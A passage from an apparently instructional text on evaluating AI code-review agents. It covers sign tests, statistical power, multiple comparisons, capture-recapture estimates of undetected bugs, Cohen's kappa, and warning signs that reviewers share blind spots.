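The difference is significant (p = 0.017) only if all 24 runs count as independent, but repeated runs on the same bug tend to give the same result. Across the four versions Kwon tested, in 21 of the 32 groups of three runs, either all three runs found the bug or none did. Grouping the repeats by case raises p to 0.0625, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

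A sign test shows where this number comes from. It asks only which version did better on each case and ignores ties. If the two versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any case where they differed, as in a coin toss. The chance that either version would win all d of those cases is:

p = 2 × (½)^d

Here the versions tied on three cases and the two-pass version won the other five, so p = 2/32 = 0.0625. With six wins and no losses, p would be 2/64, or about 0.031. A sign test therefore needs at least six cases in which the versions differ, all favoring the same version, to reach the 5% level. A version that loses one case needs eight wins to reach that level.

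Eight cases are therefore too few to detect anything except a very large effect. Kwon calculates that an 80% chance of a significant result requires 15 cases if the better version wins half and ties the rest, or 25 if it wins 30% and ties the rest. Real comparisons usually need more, because the better version will lose some cases. More repeats make the result for each bug more reliable, but they don't show how the reviewer handles other bugs.

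Repeats show how much results vary by chance. The version that reached 22 had already found 20 on its first pass, using the same stored prompts as the version that found 14. So six of the eight runs separating them came from differences between first passes, and only two from the second pass. Kwon didn't record every model version and setting, so something other than chance may have contributed. A team should record these details and alternate between the versions it compares, so that a provider's update affects them equally.

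The number of comparisons also matters. Kwon made four, and correcting for that alone raised the smallest p-value from 0.017 to 0.068. A team that tries 20 prompts and reports the best one will often find an improvement that isn't real, so it should choose its main comparison before it sees any results.

### Estimating the bugs that nobody found

For real changes, the team doesn't know how many bugs they contain. Biologists counting fish in a lake have a similar problem, so they catch some, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

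The same method, called capture and recapture, works with two reviewers. If one finds n₁ bugs, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

In Song's experiment, Claude found 56 planted errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both found 35 of the same ones. The estimated total is 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. Together the models found 85 different errors, so a team that relied on the estimate would think about 17 remained. But Song had planted 150, so 65 remained.

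The estimate is too low because the two models tended to miss the same errors. The number of errors found by both was therefore higher than the 24 or so expected from independent reviewers, and a larger overlap gives a smaller estimate.

Errors that neither reviewer can recognise don't affect the estimate. If Song had planted another 100 of them, the three counts would have stayed the same, and so would the estimate of 102. When the reviewers are similar, a team should therefore treat the result as a rough minimum. A high estimate means the review probably isn't finished, but a low one doesn't show that few bugs remain.

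Using two different kinds of check can produce the opposite error, an overestimate. In the railway signalling experiment, code readers and testers tended to miss different faults, so the formula would overestimate the total by about 6%. False alarms that appear on only one list also inflate the estimate, so the team should confirm findings before counting them.

### Signs that the reviewers share one opinion

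Frequent agreement may mean only that most changes pass. In Jarmak's example, two graders each pass 90 of 100 items. They both pass 85, both reject 5 and disagree on 10, so they agree 90% of the time. Two independent graders with the same pass rates would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieve:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

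Two reviewers that pass everything agree 100% of the time but catch no errors, and their kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A high kappa doesn't establish accuracy either, since two reviewers that miss the same errors can also score high. Only cases with known answers can distinguish accurate reviewers from reviewers that share the same mistakes.

Several patterns in everyday use should prompt a team to investigate:

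| Sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers almost always agree | They rely on the same document, or approve nearly everything | Add known bugs and correct changes to the queue |
| The second reviewer finds nothing that the first didn't | It sees the first reviewer's findings, or has the same blind spots | Hide the findings, then change its evidence or tools |
| Reviews repeat the description's wording | The author's account is replacing the specification | Repeat some reviews without the description |
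| Nobody questions an unclear request | Writer and reviewer read it the same way | Submit a request with a known ambiguity |
| Protected tests never fail | The writer can see them, or they repeat its assumptions | Run them on programs with known bugs |
| People approve large changes within seconds | They assume the agents have checked everything | Ask for a written reason on a sample of approvals |
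| Users find bugs that every stage approved | No stage had the evidence, or all misread it | Repeat each stage with its original inputs |

The last sign is the most serious, and each such bug can show where the process needs to change. If the firm overcharges for a hire after every stage has approved the working-days function, the team should first find out which stages had the manager's example. If none did, the missing example is the problem, and adding another reviewer would waste money. If the protected tests included the example, the team should check whether those tests ran on the released version.
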